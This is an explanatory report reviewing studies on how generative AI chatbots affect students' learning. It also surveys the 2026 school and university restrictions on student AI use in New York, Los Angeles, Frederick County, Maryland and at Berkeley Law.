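*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with nearly 1,000 pupils at a large Turkish high school in autumn 2023. The pupils came from about fifty classes in grades 9 to 11. In each of four 90-minute mathematics sessions, they practised problems and then took an exam without any help. The researchers randomly assigned whole classes to practise without AI, with an ordinary chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-4, or with a tutoring chatbot built on the same model. The tutoring chatbot had hints designed by teachers and was instructed not to give away the answer.

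KQED's *Kids Who Use ChatGPT as a Study Assistant Do Worse on Tests* gives the results compared with the pupils who had no chatbot:

| Chatbot during practice | Practice problems solved | Exam without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 48% more | 17% lower |
| Hint-giving | 127% more | about the same |

Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, put the two exam effects at −0.19 SD and −0.01 SD. The first, from the ordinary chatbot, would move a pupil from the middle of the group to about the 42nd percentile. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, the pupils did not notice that they had learned less. Hamsa Bastani told Knowledge at Wharton that she worried about people using these tools "as a crutch" and never building the skills they need to use them well.

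The experiment is evidence against unrestricted access to chatbots, because pupils with the ordinary chatbot did worse than pupils with none. The hint-giving version, which ran on the same model, prevented that loss, as a ban would have. The result therefore best supports a rule that pupils may practise only with chatbots that don't give them the answers. Few of the school policies described earlier make this distinction.

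The experiment doesn't support requiring schools to offer AI. The hint-giving version prevented harm but did not raise exam scores, a distinction that *On-Premises Multi-Course RAG Tutoring for Business Education* (2026) also draws. A school that kept chatbots out of its mathematics practice would have had the same exam results and saved teachers the work of preparing hints. A rule about which kind of AI tool pupils may use works only where they can't open an ordinary chatbot instead, which means in class and not at home.

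### Tutors at Harvard, in Nigeria and in Sierra Leone

In other trials, students learned more with an AI tutor. For *AI Tutoring Outperforms Active Learning* (2024), Kestin, Miller and colleagues taught part of an introductory physics course at Harvard with a chatbot they had built for it. They told it to make students try a problem before it revealed the answer, and Kestin gave it the same feedback notes he planned to use in class. Students learned some material with the tutor and some in class, in a randomly assigned order. According to garyliang's summary in *AI tutoring outperforms active learning*, the 194 students learned over twice as much with the tutor as in class, in less time.

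The class was a strong comparison because students worked on problems together while a lecturer gave feedback. But these were Harvard students, the tests came immediately after the lessons, and the tutor had materials that an ordinary chatbot lacks. Kestin told KQED that such a tutor should not replace teachers.

The World Bank tried a free, off-the-shelf chatbot in a six-week after-school English programme at nine public schools in Benin City, Nigeria, in June and July 2024 (De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues, 2025, *From Chalkboards to Chatbots*). The pupils were about 15 years old. Of those eligible, 52 percent volunteered, and places were assigned by lottery. Those selected attended up to twelve 90-minute sessions, working in pairs with Microsoft Copilot. A teacher started each session with a prepared prompt and kept the pupils on task.

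Pupils who won a place scored 0.31 SD higher on a final test that covered English, digital skills and knowledge of AI, and about 0.23 SD higher on the English part alone. They also did 0.21 SD better on the ordinary end-of-year English exam, which covered far more than the programme had. This is useful evidence because the programme's designers hadn't written that exam. Girls and pupils who were already doing well gained most.

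Students who won a place got up to 18 hours of extra supervised English, while those who lost got none. Some of the gain would probably have come from any decent tuition, and the trial can't show how much the chatbot added. San Martin and Sajid (2025) reran the analysis for the World Bank and reproduced every table and figure, which rules out calculation errors but doesn't solve this problem. The prediction that a full year would raise scores by 1.2 to 2.2 SD is much less well supported than the trial's measured gain, because it assumes that later sessions would help as much as earlier ones.

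A 2026 trial in Sierra Leone, summarised by Contractor and Reyes, avoids part of the difficulty because pupils used the chatbot in ordinary lessons. Google's LearnLM team randomised 48 mathematics classrooms in grades 7 and 8. For eight weeks, the treated classes used a guided-learning mode of Google's Gemini in half of their weekly lessons, an arrangement half-way between a ban and open access. They scored 0.26 standard deviations higher than the control classes on an unaided test. Google makes Gemini, and about a fifth of the 1,763 enrolled pupils are missing from the analysis, so an independent replication would be valuable.

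### Students left to themselves

In all of these successful trials, either someone had set the chatbot up to teach or a teacher was in the room, and neither is true of most homework.

*The Generative AI Learning Penalty* (Strömberg, Lei and Wu, 2026) followed 26,811 pupils in grades 7 to 12 in one county in central China over 30 months. It compared pupils before and after they started using AI with pupils who never did. After about six months of use, homework scores had risen by 18 percent and the time per assignment had fallen from 64 minutes to 45, but scores on monthly closed-book exams had fallen by 20 percent. Pupils who had used AI for two years or more scored 18 percent lower on the university entrance exam and 24 percent lower on the senior high school entrance exam.

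About 81 percent of the users finished their homework so quickly, and with such good marks, that they were probably copying the answers. The losses were concentrated among these users. Users who spent as long on homework as non-users did about as well in exams.

The direction of this result is believable, but its size is hard to accept. Monthly exam scores fell by 1.4 SD, enough to take a pupil from the middle of the group to about the 8th percentile. Strömberg and colleagues explain that averaging over seven to nine subjects narrows the spread of scores, and that the effect would be about half as large on the usual scale. That is still several times the loss in Turkey. Pupils also chose whether to use AI, and in June 2025 they reported when they had started, either from memory or from an app's registration date. A pupil might have started using AI because they were losing interest in school,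 although Strömberg and colleagues found that falls this large were extremely rare among non-users.

American data show a similar pattern with smaller numbers. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026) used ten years of records from ALEKS, an online mathematics program, to compare word problems, which students can paste into a chatbot, with graph problems, which they have to solve by moving things on the screen. In the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, the time spent on word problems fell relative to graph problems by 27 percent among college students, 31 percent among high school pupils and 9 percent among middle school pupils. It did not detectably change in Grade 5. The difference disappeared when college students took a supervised assessment, so they had not become faster at word problems themselves.

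Rismanchian and colleagues then looked at supervised questions that tested what college students had retained. The odds of answering a word problem correctly had fallen by 25 percent relative to graph problems, which would take a student from 60 percent right to about 53 percent. The estimate is imprecise, with a plausible range of 2 to 44 percent, and nobody observed whether the students used AI. Several of the researchers work for McGraw Hill, which sells ALEKS.

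*Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning* (2026) reports a randomised trial in a university course on mathematical proof. In the trial, 75 students got early access to a chatbot and AI feedback on homework, while 78 had to wait. Early access raised homework scores by 2.56 points. On the midterm exam, taken without AI, the early group averaged 69.95 and the later group 71.52, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

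If students everywhere were handing in better homework without learning more, grades should have risen most in courses that rely on take-home work. Zumel Dumlao and colleagues found no robust rise of this kind in the records of 138,386 University of Michigan students. Other studies did find rises, of roughly one point out of 100 at an Israeli university and up to 0.12 on a four-point scale at a public university in Texas. The three studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest, because all of these effects are small.

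Grades are a poor measure of learning, since pupils in Turkey scored higher in practice but learned less. Michigan students' ratings of how well they understood their courses did not fall, but this is weak evidence that they learned as much, because the Turkish pupils did not notice that they had learned less.

### Essays, and how students use the chatbot

A much smaller study got attention for its brain recordings. In 2025 Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology recorded the brain activity of 54 adults while they wrote short essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine or with neither. ChatGPT users showed weaker connectivity, meaning less coordinated activity between brain regions, and had more trouble recalling their arguments. Only 18 people came back for the last session, in which some switched conditions. Weaker activity is unsurprising when a machine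 does part of the writing, and it does not show lasting damage to the brain. The study also didn't test whether anyone had learned a subject.

Contractor and Reyes ran an experiment with 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College in Vermont in spring 2025. Students had up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay of about 500 words. Proctors supervised separate rooms for students who could and couldn't use ChatGPT. Those allowed to use it scored 7.2 percentage points (0.28 standard deviations) higher on an unaided test immediately afterwards. A week later they were still 3.9 points ahead, and graders rated their new, unaided essays somewhat higher.

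These gains are uncertain. More students in the AI group admitted breaking the rules on the first test, and excluding everyone who admitted it cuts the gain to 0.15 SD. Nobody broke the rules a week later, but the differences then were just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. The time limit also matters, because students who had to stay in a room for 35 minutes couldn't use the chatbot to finish early, as the Chinese pupils did. Contractor and Reyes make this point and do not conclude that widespread use will raise learning.

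Their chat records show that most users asked ChatGPT for explanations. The 9 percent who used it only to do the work for them handed in much better essays than students without AI, but a week later that advantage was gone. This fits the Chinese result, though the group was only about six people.

Randomly assigning students to be steered gives better evidence than comparing students who chose different habits. Contractor and Reyes found six experiments that gave all learners the same tool and steered some of them away from just taking answers. In four of them, including the one in Turkey, the steered learners did better on later tests, by 0.13 to 0.78 SD. Results were mixed for written advice, which is the cheapest method and the most like syllabus guidance. It helped in one experiment, but at the University of Nottingham students only pasted in fewer questions, and their exam scores did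 not change.

### Averaging the trials

Contractor and Reyes also pooled 14 randomised studies that compared students with and without AI on an unaided test. The average effect was a gain of 0.19 SD, with a plausible range from 0.08 to 0.29. The studies differed widely. Four involved medical or dental trainees, and the results ranged from the loss in Turkey to a gain of 0.86 SD among undergraduates who reviewed engineering material with structured prompts. Supporters of AI in schools can fairly quote the average, but it is weak evidence of what an unsupervised fourteen-year-old will do with a chatbot.

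A review of university studies, *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education* (2026), found that effects did not differ significantly by length of the course of study, platform or model version. This may still be consistent with the idea that the kind of tool matters, because comparing platforms mostly means comparing one general chatbot with another, whereas Bastani and colleagues compared two ways of setting up the same chatbot.

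### Brookings and the case against its conclusion

The Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, concluded in 2026 that the risks of generative AI in children's education currently "overshadow its benefits", Mills Rodrigo reports. It based this on a review of several hundred studies and on interviews and focus groups with pupils, parents, teachers and technology experts in 50 countries. Fairplay, a children's advocacy group, published a letter in which more than 200 organisations and experts called for a five-year pause, citing risks to learning and mental health. The *Digital Education Outlook 2026* from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, reached a conclusion similar to that of the Chinese study, according to To Vima.

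The evidence on learning mostly supports Brookings on general chatbots that pupils use alone for homework, but not on supervised lessons with a tool set up to teach. De Simone and colleagues take the opposing view that AI tutoring, "when designed and used properly", can transform education where resources are scarce. A pupil in Benin City who would otherwise get no extra English lessons has more to gain than one with a good teacher and a small class. Test scores alone can't settle the disagreement, because they don't measure some of the risks that worry Brookings and Fairplay, such as those to mental health.

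### Young children, long periods and bans

New York's 2026 ban, which the city defended partly on grounds of learning, runs through eighth grade, but nearly all of these experiments involved older students. The Sierra Leone trial is an exception, with students at the top of that range. For primary school, *An ODeL-based teacher professional development framework for teacher-facilitated human–AI collaboration* (2026) cites a single study in which a specially built version of ChatGPT improved pupils' work on word problems, and calls it promising but "not yet generalisable". Younger children are probably worse at noticing when a chatbot is wrong, which is a sensible reason for caution, but none of these studies measured how an ordinary chatbot affects a seven-year-old learning to read.

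The randomised trials are also short, lasting from a single session to a few months. The Chinese and ALEKS studies cover years but are not randomised. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) describes a British classroom trial of a mathematics tutor and acknowledges that it measured only immediate results. The paper says that finding lasting effects would require giving pupils one kind of support for months and following them to external exams.

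None of these studies compares schools that ban chatbots with schools that allow them. The trials compare students who have a chatbot with students who don't, and a school rule only partly controls access. The Chinese pupils' learning losses came mainly through homework, which a network block at school doesn't affect. Permission doesn't guarantee use either, since about 30 percent of the Middlebury students who could use AI didn't. The effect of a ban, good or bad, is therefore likely to be smaller than the trials suggest. To measure it, a district would have to introduce the rule in some schools before others and give pupils in all the schools the same supervised exam.

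## Schools restrict AI again, 2026

The two largest American school districts announced new restrictions on AI within hours of each other on 2 September 2026, before anyone had measured how banning chatbots in schools affects learning. Fairfax County, Virginia, which had blocked ChatGPT in 2023, had already restricted generative AI in July until its school board could adopt a formal policy, according to FFXnow (2026). Some board members wanted to keep allowing projects such as an award-winning app that pupils had built to analyse misinformation and bias in news stories. That month, after a fight over AI detection, the board in nearby Manassas instead approved a conduct code that does not mention AI, as Kiser (2026) reports in *No ChatGPT Ban*.

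### New York: from a traffic light to a moratorium

New York's March draft put almost every use of AI by pupils in its yellow category, which left the decision to each teacher (Mills Rodrigo, 2026, *America's Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums*). Most universities also leave the decision to individual professors, but under the draft a third-grade teacher would have made it for eight-year-olds in every subject, rather than for adults in one.

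The AI Moratorium (AIM) Coalition, a group of teachers, pupils and parents founded the previous autumn, was already campaigning for a two-year ban on AI in classrooms. After an intense backlash, the schools chancellor, Kamar Samuels, admitted that the draft had "missed the mark". The department paused it and stopped buying software over the summer. Some of the anger was about products that schools already had. Lincoln Restler, a Brooklyn council member, said he had received dozens of complaints the year before from parents whose children were learning to read by talking into AI programs. At the September announcement, a reporter pointed out that as late as that summer the department had no list of the AI products in its schools, according to the transcript in the NYC Mayor's Office's *Mayor Mamdani Holds Press Conference To Make Education Announcement With Chancellor Samuels* (2026).

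Eight days before schools opened, Mayor Zohran Mamdani announced that New York City pupils from 2-K, the city's programme for two-year-olds, through eighth grade may not use any software with student-facing generative AI in the 2026–27 school year (NYC Mayor's Office, *Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First*, 2026). The ban covers nearly 600,000 children, about two-thirds of the school system. Companion chatbots, which offer emotional or mental health support, are banned in every grade.

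High school pupils get two 45-minute lessons a year on what AI is, where it is biased and how it may affect their careers. At most 50,000 of them, roughly one in six, may also take part in five pilots. Each school can enter up to five classes, and a trained teacher must supervise.

| Pilot tool | What pupils do with it | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Quill | Close reading and use of evidence in English | 15 minutes a week |
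| Edia | Mathematics with step-by-step coaching | 20 minutes a week |
| Brisk Teaching | Guided practice on texts or videos the teacher selects | 10 to 20 minutes, once or twice a week |
| Playlab | Assignment-specific apps, with checks of the output for bias and reasoning | Two assignments per marking period |
| Intel AI-Ready Schools | Semester-long projects on community problems | One class period a week |

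Mamdani stressed that none of the five is a chatbot. Edia is meant to coach pupils and make them explain their reasoning, much like the hint-giving tutor in the Turkish experiment. So for high schools New York has distinguished between tools that coach and chatbots that hand over answers, which is the distinction the evidence best supports.

The policy exempts assistive technology for pupils with disabilities, pupils who are learning English, and those in career programmes such as computer science. City Hall's examples were an app that translates between teachers and families and eye-tracking software that lets a pupil with severe cerebral palsy type. The second is an exemption from the screen-time limits announced the same day, since eye typing does not involve generative AI. Teachers may still use AI to plan lessons and do administrative work, but not to grade.

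Mamdani said he had "yet to see a study showing that AI is beneficial" to elementary and middle school pupils, apart from research that the companies had sponsored. The Sierra Leone trial in grades 7 and 8 did find a gain, but Google's own team ran it. His claim is roughly fair, but it doesn't show that AI harms young children, which researchers have hardly tested either. The moratorium puts the burden of proof on the sellers, which is reasonable when a school system is buying something for a six-year-old. Mamdani compared AI to cooking, where a six-year-old is too young to use a stove and a sixteen-year-old can learn.

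The policy is vague about enforcement. When asked whether pupils who used AI would be punished, Mamdani named no penalty and said he trusted principals, superintendents and teachers. When asked about cheating at home, Samuels promised teachers more support and mentioned conversations with parents. The moratorium therefore seems not to cover a seventh-grader who uses a chatbot at home to outline her essay and correct the grammar, and her teacher has to decide whether that was allowed.

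### Los Angeles: every grade, by surprise

The Los Angeles restriction covers all grades and came with far fewer details. District staff disclosed it at the first meeting of a school board committee on AI, and the board members present had not known about it. Kelly Gonez, the committee's chair, had thought that the previous year's rules for pupils aged 13 and over still applied. *LAUSD Adopts Moratorium on Student AI Use* (Blume, 2026) reports that senior administrators acted on their own authority, in the spirit of the board's unanimous June vote to limit screen time. Another member, Nick Melvoin, said he felt "some discomfort" that the step "didn't really come from the board", though neither he nor Gonez opposed it. Parents from the campaign group Schools Beyond Screens, who had come to ask for a moratorium, rewrote their speeches at the meeting to express thanks.

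The block applies to an estimated 378,000 pupils. On district Chromebooks, a web filter called Lightspeed blocks every site and app it classifies as an AI tool, and tablets have a comparable block, Dale (2026) reports. In 2022 the district blocked only ChatGPT. The new filter also works on pupils' own computers when they sign in with their district accounts, but not when they use personal accounts. The district's chief academic officer, Pia Sadaqatmal, said there was not yet a policy on what pupils may do on devices the district does not own. Teachers can still use AI on their devices.

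Pupils who have only a district laptop have therefore lost access that classmates with a computer at home still have. In 2023 Alberto Carvalho, then superintendent, gave this inequality as his reason for relaxing the first block.

### Frederick County: a pilot, then a ban

The school district in Frederick County, Maryland, changed its position on AI within a few weeks. In July its director of curriculum, Scott Murphy, saw no need to change the district's AI policy and said the district was considering Google's Gemini, according to Cecil TV's *Maryland school districts face fall deadline to set AI policies*. When the school year began, the district let middle and high school pupils use Gemini with a teacher's permission and blocked other AI platforms on its devices. Murphy said Gemini was the only tool the district had evaluated and found to meet the state's standards for safety and privacy.

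Board members objected that parents had received no warning. TechSpot's *School district makes dramatic U-turn on AI* (2026) lists their other worries, including AI-generated inappropriate images of pupils, bullying, bad mental health advice, and teachers being unable to turn Gemini off on pupils' devices.

On 7 October the board met to choose a cut-off age. The district's leadership recommended a ban through fifth grade, and most members seemed to lean towards eighth. *What other newspapers are saying* (Williamsport Sun-Gazette, 2026), a reprinted editorial in favour of the ban, reports that four teachers from one high school and a former student member of the board asked for a ban in all grades. Thora Mintz, the current student member, then said she would prefer that too, and several adult members agreed. Chad King Wilson Sr. withdrew his motion for a ban through eighth grade and proposed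 one for everybody. It passed 6–1, as *Frederick County School Board votes to ban AI use* (Rajaee, 2026) also reports. Rae Gallagher, who voted against it, said that the Gemini pilot already had guardrails, that AI was useful for studying, and that a ban might leave high school pupils less prepared for college.

The ban has three exceptions: lessons in AI literacy, courses and extracurricular activities that require AI, and any other use approved by the superintendent or a designee. TechSpot also lists accommodations for disabled pupils. The third exception could allow almost any use, so on paper Frederick still has a permission rule with a strict default. The main change is that teachers can no longer give permission, which matters a lot in practice because a superintendent's office can't approve a use in the middle of a lesson as a teacher can.

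Smaller districts in Colorado, Kansas, Minnesota, Texas and Washington have also blocked or limited tools such as ChatGPT, and some allow approved platforms under a teacher's supervision (Sequeira, 2026, *The largest US school districts restrict student AI use*).

### How the new rules differ from the 2023 blocks

New York's two bans are the easiest to compare, because the same department imposed both.

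| | Block of 2023 | Moratorium of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Target | ChatGPT's website | All student-facing generative AI, including features inside other products |
| People covered | Everyone on the department's devices and network, teachers included | Pupils through eighth grade, with tight limits in high school |
| Length | No end date; dropped in May 2023 | One school year, then a review |
| Exceptions | Schools and individuals could ask for access | Disability, English learners, career programmes |
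| Reasons given | Safety, accuracy, harm to learning | Harm to learning, privacy, distrust of vendors |

Cheating, the reason Seattle and Los Angeles gave for their first blocks, was no longer the main argument for restricting AI in 2026. Samuels did not want technology "to do our students' thinking for them", and he worried that neither parents nor teachers understood how some products collected data. Mamdani said that AI companies exist to make a profit, whether they build sports-betting models or education tools. The Frederick board discussed bullying and mental health.

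A school ban can address several of these concerns much better than it could address cheating. A district decides which companies receive its pupils' data, and it can stop that sharing completely by switching the products off. It also controls lessons, so pupils who used to talk to a computer in reading class can talk to a teacher again. Mental health is harder to protect, because the ban on companion chatbots stops the city from providing them but doesn't stop a fourteen-year-old from confiding in one at night on her own phone. Harm to learning is harder still to prevent, because in the large Chinese study most of it came through homework.

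The other new element is screen time. Los Angeles, Fairfax and New York all restricted AI alongside limits on devices in general. In *Nation's 2nd Largest District Moves to Limit Student Screen Use*, Langreo and Prothero (2026) reported in April that the Los Angeles board had ordered maximum screen times by grade and barred pupils from using devices through first grade. Fairfax withdrew its tablets and laptops from pre-kindergarten and kindergarten, except for pupils who need them for a disability, translation or language support. New York ended individual device use through second grade and recommends no more than 30 minutes a day in grades 3 to 5 and 45 minutes in grades 6 to 8. A parent who wants less screen time has reason to object to an AI tutor even if it teaches well. In November Baltimore County, which had also blocked ChatGPT in 2023, was phasing out Amira, an AI program that elementary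 pupils use to practise reading, while parents called for less screen time. Griffith (2026) notes in *Baltimore County schools phase out AI reading bot* that people had once credited the program with raising test scores.

### Campaigns for longer moratoriums

Parents' groups mostly regard one year as a start. The AIM Coalition called New York's policy a "step in the right direction" but still wants two years with no exceptions for high schools. Kyle DeAngelis, a third-grade teacher in Harlem and coalition member, told Mills Rodrigo he was surprised by how quickly the movement had grown. In Chicago, about half of the candidates for the November school board election had signed a pledge for a three-year moratorium by early September. The letter published by the children's advocacy group Fairplay calls for five years.

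Mamdani said the policy would last one year so that the city could look at the results and then extend or amend it. The length matters less than what happens during that time. A study that follows children to an external exam needs more than a year, which supports the demands for a longer moratorium. But a three-year moratorium would end in 2029 with findings about the tools of 2026, and the tools change much faster than that.

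The campaigns have spread between cities. Schools Beyond Screens, which had pressed for the screen limits and the AI moratorium in Los Angeles, had members in Baltimore by December who wanted to influence that city's technology policy, according to *Baltimore parents, teachers join national push to ban AI in schools* (Lora, 2026). Nicki Petrossi, a mother who co-founded the Tech-Safe Learning Coalition, told Axios about a parent whose five-year-old "still believes in the Tooth Fairy" and has to interact with chatbots. The campaigns have succeeded partly because much of what they oppose is AI for very small children, which has few defenders even among people who like the technology.

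An NPR/Ipsos poll of teachers, cited in Axios' *AI backlash comes to the classroom* (2026), gives the restrictions some support. In it, 55 percent said pupils mostly use AI as a shortcut to avoid work, 54 percent said it makes critical thinking harder to build, and 57 percent said it makes it harder to tell what pupils know. More than half said their school had given them no guidance on how to handle it. The first three answers are opinions about AI's effects, and none of the four shows that teachers want a ban. The lack of guidance could equally be a reason to set clear conditions of use.

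### The critics

On the day New York announced its policy, before the details were out, Jean-Claude Brizard called it a "knee-jerk reaction". Brizard runs the education non-profit Digital Promise and used to lead the Chicago schools. David Banks had used nearly the same words about the block he lifted in 2023. Brizard's main concern was inequality. In *New York, Los Angeles Restrict Student AI Use. Will Other Districts Follow?* (Klein, 2026), he said that children of middle-class and richer parents will learn to use AI at home, and "the poor kids in New York City will be the ones who will suffer".

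Whether Brizard is right depends on how richer children use their access to AI. If they only use a chatbot to finish their homework faster, poorer children are not missing much. But he has a point if richer parents sit with their children and show them how to question its answers, because most other children would get that only at school. New York does teach about AI in high school, though that is late for his purposes. His objection is stronger against Los Angeles, where even students about to leave for college or a job can't use AI on district devices.

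Janice Jackson, another former head of the Chicago schools, worried about pupils with special needs and those learning English, for whom technology can adapt lessons. New York and Frederick wrote exceptions for at least some of these pupils. Los Angeles officials mentioned no exceptions when they announced the block.

Other critics think the rules are too weak. Kelly Clancy, who leads the New York group Parents for AI Caution in Educational Spaces, said that after second grade the screen-time limits were "easily ignored recommendations" and that the pilots would turn high school pupils into guinea pigs. Martina Meijer, who teaches fourth grade in the city, wants the moratorium extended to high schools because of the mental health crisis among teenagers. The learning experiments give little reason to bar supervised tools like those in the pilots, but exam scores are weak evidence about mental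 health.

The districts differed in how much they consulted the public. Keri Rodrigues, president of the National Parents Union, called the New York policy "a political mess" and complained that parents had been promised a say but saw the rules only once they were finished, according to Klein. Restler and other council members praised Samuels for listening widely before he acted. Both accounts may be true. The department held months of meetings, but when it announced the policy, it had not yet told schools exactly which products it was turning off. Los Angeles consulted less, and not even the elected board knew about the decision beforehand. Frederick's board responded to people at its meeting, but in one evening it extended the ban to four more grades than it had been leaning towards.

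### Switching it off

The practical objection to a ban is that schools can no longer enforce it by blocking one website. Klein (2026), in *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything*, describes turning off generative AI across a whole district as very difficult and maybe impossible. Gemini can appear when a pupil runs an ordinary search on a school Chromebook, and PowerPoint and Canva also have generative features. A filter that blocks websites by category can stop ChatGPT, but not generative features inside approved programs. A pupil who reads the AI summary at the top of the search results would break a literal ban on all student-facing generative AI.

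New York is going through its products one by one and disabling the AI parts of more than 38 programs, including Amira and the products of HMH, a large publisher of reading materials. Schools have to stop using any product whose AI can't be turned off. Michael Mulgrew, president of the city's teachers' union, said in ABC News' *NYC, the nation's largest school district, bans AI for students* (2026) that the policy "leaves many questions unanswered" and that the city should demand safeguards from suppliers when it buys, so that teachers don't have to work out afterwards whether a program complies.

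He is probably right about who has leverage over suppliers. A teacher in Frederick could not turn Gemini off, but a district with about 900,000 pupils can tell a supplier that it will lose the contract unless its product has an off switch. If suppliers then build one, smaller districts will get it too. This may be the most lasting effect of New York's moratorium, whatever happens to the rule.

The districts have largely left staff use alone, and critics have attacked that from both sides. The AIM Coalition wants tighter limits on teachers. Stanford SCALE's commentary *Schools Ban AI For Students While Teachers Get It Free* contrasts the bans with a growing body of research on AI that pupils use directly. Treating staff and pupils differently is not inconsistent, though, because a teacher who has AI draft a worksheet already knows the subject that pupils are in school to learn.

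### The new state laws

Utah's Republican legislature and New York's socialist mayor both chose to restrict AI in schools, as Klein observes. Their restrictions differ, however. Utah's 2026 law bars schools from using AI to grade pupils' work or make high-stakes decisions about their learning, and it limits screen time, especially in the early grades. It mostly protects pupils from the school's own use of AI, so a Utah teacher could presumably still have a class use a chatbot within the screen limits. New York sets the same rule on grading through guidance to its teachers.

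More than a dozen states considered similar bills in 2026, and seven enacted laws on school devices and digital tools. In New York State, a bill from Assembly Member Robert Carroll would extend a policy much like the city's to districts that have not adopted one. Federal advice has been mixed. In May the Surgeon General's office recommended that schools limit screen time, while the Education Department's head of school policy, Kirsten Baesler, told schools to consider a tool's educational value as well as how long pupils use it.

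Maryland's law, the Artificial Intelligence Ready Schools Act, requires the state to issue guidelines and districts to have policies. Katie Fry Hester, a Democratic state senator, had found existing policies "all over the map" and considered a district with hardly any guidance the worst case, according to Kiowa County Press' *As AI use in schools grows, lawmakers and districts scramble*. A version of the bill published by the Maryland General Assembly also provides a rubric for districts to assess AI tools and makes AI literacy part of the state's computer science standards by June 2027.

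The law's deadline fell in the autumn, just after New York and Los Angeles had acted, so school boards across Maryland were discussing AI when parents were most worried about it. The law did not require any restrictions, and the boards reached very different conclusions. Frederick banned AI, while Wicomico County, on the state's Eastern Shore, drafted a policy under which pupils cite AI like any other source. "We're not looking to ban AI," the county's finance and operations chief, Brian Raygor, told WBOC, a local television station, adding that a ban would probably be impossible.

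Anne Arundel County was still undecided in November. Its board had discussed a draft that tells the district to set conditions and limits on pupils' use of AI, and parents and teachers pressed for stricter rules. One parent asked, "Why are we rushing to embrace AI blindly?" (Calefati, 2026, *Anne Arundel parents, teachers urge school board to restrict AI*). The superintendent, Mark Bedell, then held a series of public meetings before recommending anything, and Calefati's *Ban it or embrace it?* (2026) found the parents divided. The meetings took longer than Frederick's single evening, and they gave people who like the technology a chance to attend too.

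Maryland has also set up a body to advise on AI in schools, but its first report is not due until December 2027, according to Conduit Street's *Deadline for AI Policies in Local Schools Approaches in Maryland* (2026). By then the districts will have had their policies for more than a year.

### What a year of moratorium can find out

In New York, a Technology in Schools Coalition of pupils, teachers, parents, officials and experts will assess the moratorium and the pilots and publish recommendations. The Los Angeles committee has meetings scheduled until April 2027 and is due to advise the board by the end of the school year, according to K-12 Dive.

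All of New York's pilots are in high schools, so the year will produce no new evidence about AI tutors in elementary or middle school, the grades for which Mamdani said he had seen no independent study. Because the moratorium started in every school at once, the city will also be unable to tell, if reading scores rise in 2027, whether it was responsible or whether the new limits on screens or something else was.

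The high school pilots are also small. A class that uses Quill for 15 minutes a week gets about nine hours in a school year, half of what pupils in the Nigerian trial could get in six weeks. Any effect on exam results will probably be too small to see. The AIM Coalition has complained that the city has no metrics for evaluating the tools, and people who want more AI in schools should agree. City Hall plans to review evidence of instructional impact, but it hasn't said in its announcement what result would count as success.

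Without such results, the decision in summer 2027 will depend largely on who takes part in the debate. Banks was able to end the first block with an essay because few parents had organised to defend it. Mills Rodrigo expects organised opposition to any attempt to roll back the new restrictions.

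## Universities restrict and expand AI use at once, 2026

On 21 May 2026 the law school of the University of California, Berkeley, barred its students from using generative AI for most graded work. Six months later the University of California, the public system that Berkeley belongs to, signed an agreement to give all its students and teaching staff ChatGPT. Other universities also restricted AI use or expanded access to it that year, and several did both.

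### What Berkeley Law forbids

The law school's policy took effect in the summer and covers 1,120 students, according to Government Technology's *Plagiarism Issues Prompt UC Berkeley Law School to Ban AI*. The central rule, as quoted by the legal technology site LawNext, bars AI for "conceptualizing, outlining, drafting, revising, translating, or editing any work submitted for credit". The school gives examples of what it means:

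| Forbidden step | Example |
|---|---|
| Conceptualizing | Asking a tool to brainstorm a thesis |
| Outlining | Asking it to propose a structure |
| Drafting | Having it summarise a legal rule for a paper |
| Revising | Having it point out repetitive passages |
| Editing | Having it correct grammar |

Berkeley's law school bars students from writing a paper in another language and having AI translate it into English, according to Daily Journal's *Berkeley law school adopts sweeping restrictions on student AI use* (2026). Students also may not use AI in any exam, or upload assignments, readings, slides or class recordings to a generative AI system.

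For graded work, students may use AI only for research, and only to identify sources such as cases and statutes. They must verify what they find, and citing authorities that don't exist "will raise a presumption of prohibited AI use". Outside graded work, they may use a chatbot as a tutor or to prepare for class, but the difference between permitted and prohibited use can be small. Students may have AI help with study guides but may not ask it for an outline to use in a later exam. They also can't upload an assigned reading to have it explained.

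These rules are defaults, and instructors can depart from them in writing if they give proper notice and require students to disclose any AI use the instructor authorizes. Chris Hoofnagle, the law professor who drafted the policy, told the New York Times that nobody reviews these decisions and that instructors don't have to justify them, according to extracts in TaxProf Blog's *NY Times* (2026). ABA Journal's *UC Berkeley Law School restricts use of AI by students*, however, describes professors seeking exemptions, which suggests that someone has to approve them. The school also offers courses on using AI in legal practice, generally for students close to graduating.

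At Berkeley Law, a student who has a chatbot outline her essay and correct its grammar breaks the school's AI rule twice, unless her instructor has given written permission.

### The milder rule it replaced

Berkeley was among the first law schools to adopt a formal AI policy, in April 2023. According to Reuters, students could use AI for research and to correct grammar, but not in exams or to write work they submitted. The school also allowed brainstorming. Hoofnagle drafted that policy too and came to think it was "too liberal".

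His first reason was a rise in misconduct cases. He told the New York Times that the permission to correct grammar with AI had become a "get out of jail free" card, because students accused of using AI replied that they had only corrected their grammar. But the correction had changed the paper. Sometimes the chatbot altered quotations, according to The Law Reporters' *Berkeley School of Law Tightens AI Curbs* (2026).

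He also saw more work with weak legal reasoning, usually defective analysis of real cases rather than invented ones, and he partly blamed the permission to brainstorm. Some students announced solutions they had found while talking to ChatGPT that other people had already published. The models had also improved so much since 2023 that a model could write a research paper "soup to nuts".

The misconduct cases are the best argument for banning even grammar correction. Under the ban, a committee that finds AI wording in a paper no longer has to work out whether the chatbot corrected the student's sentences or replaced them. But the ban doesn't make AI use easier to notice, and a chatbot's outline still leaves no trace. The law school has dealt with that problem separately by turning a number of take-home exams into proctored ones on software that locks down the computer, but it still relies on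 trust for papers.

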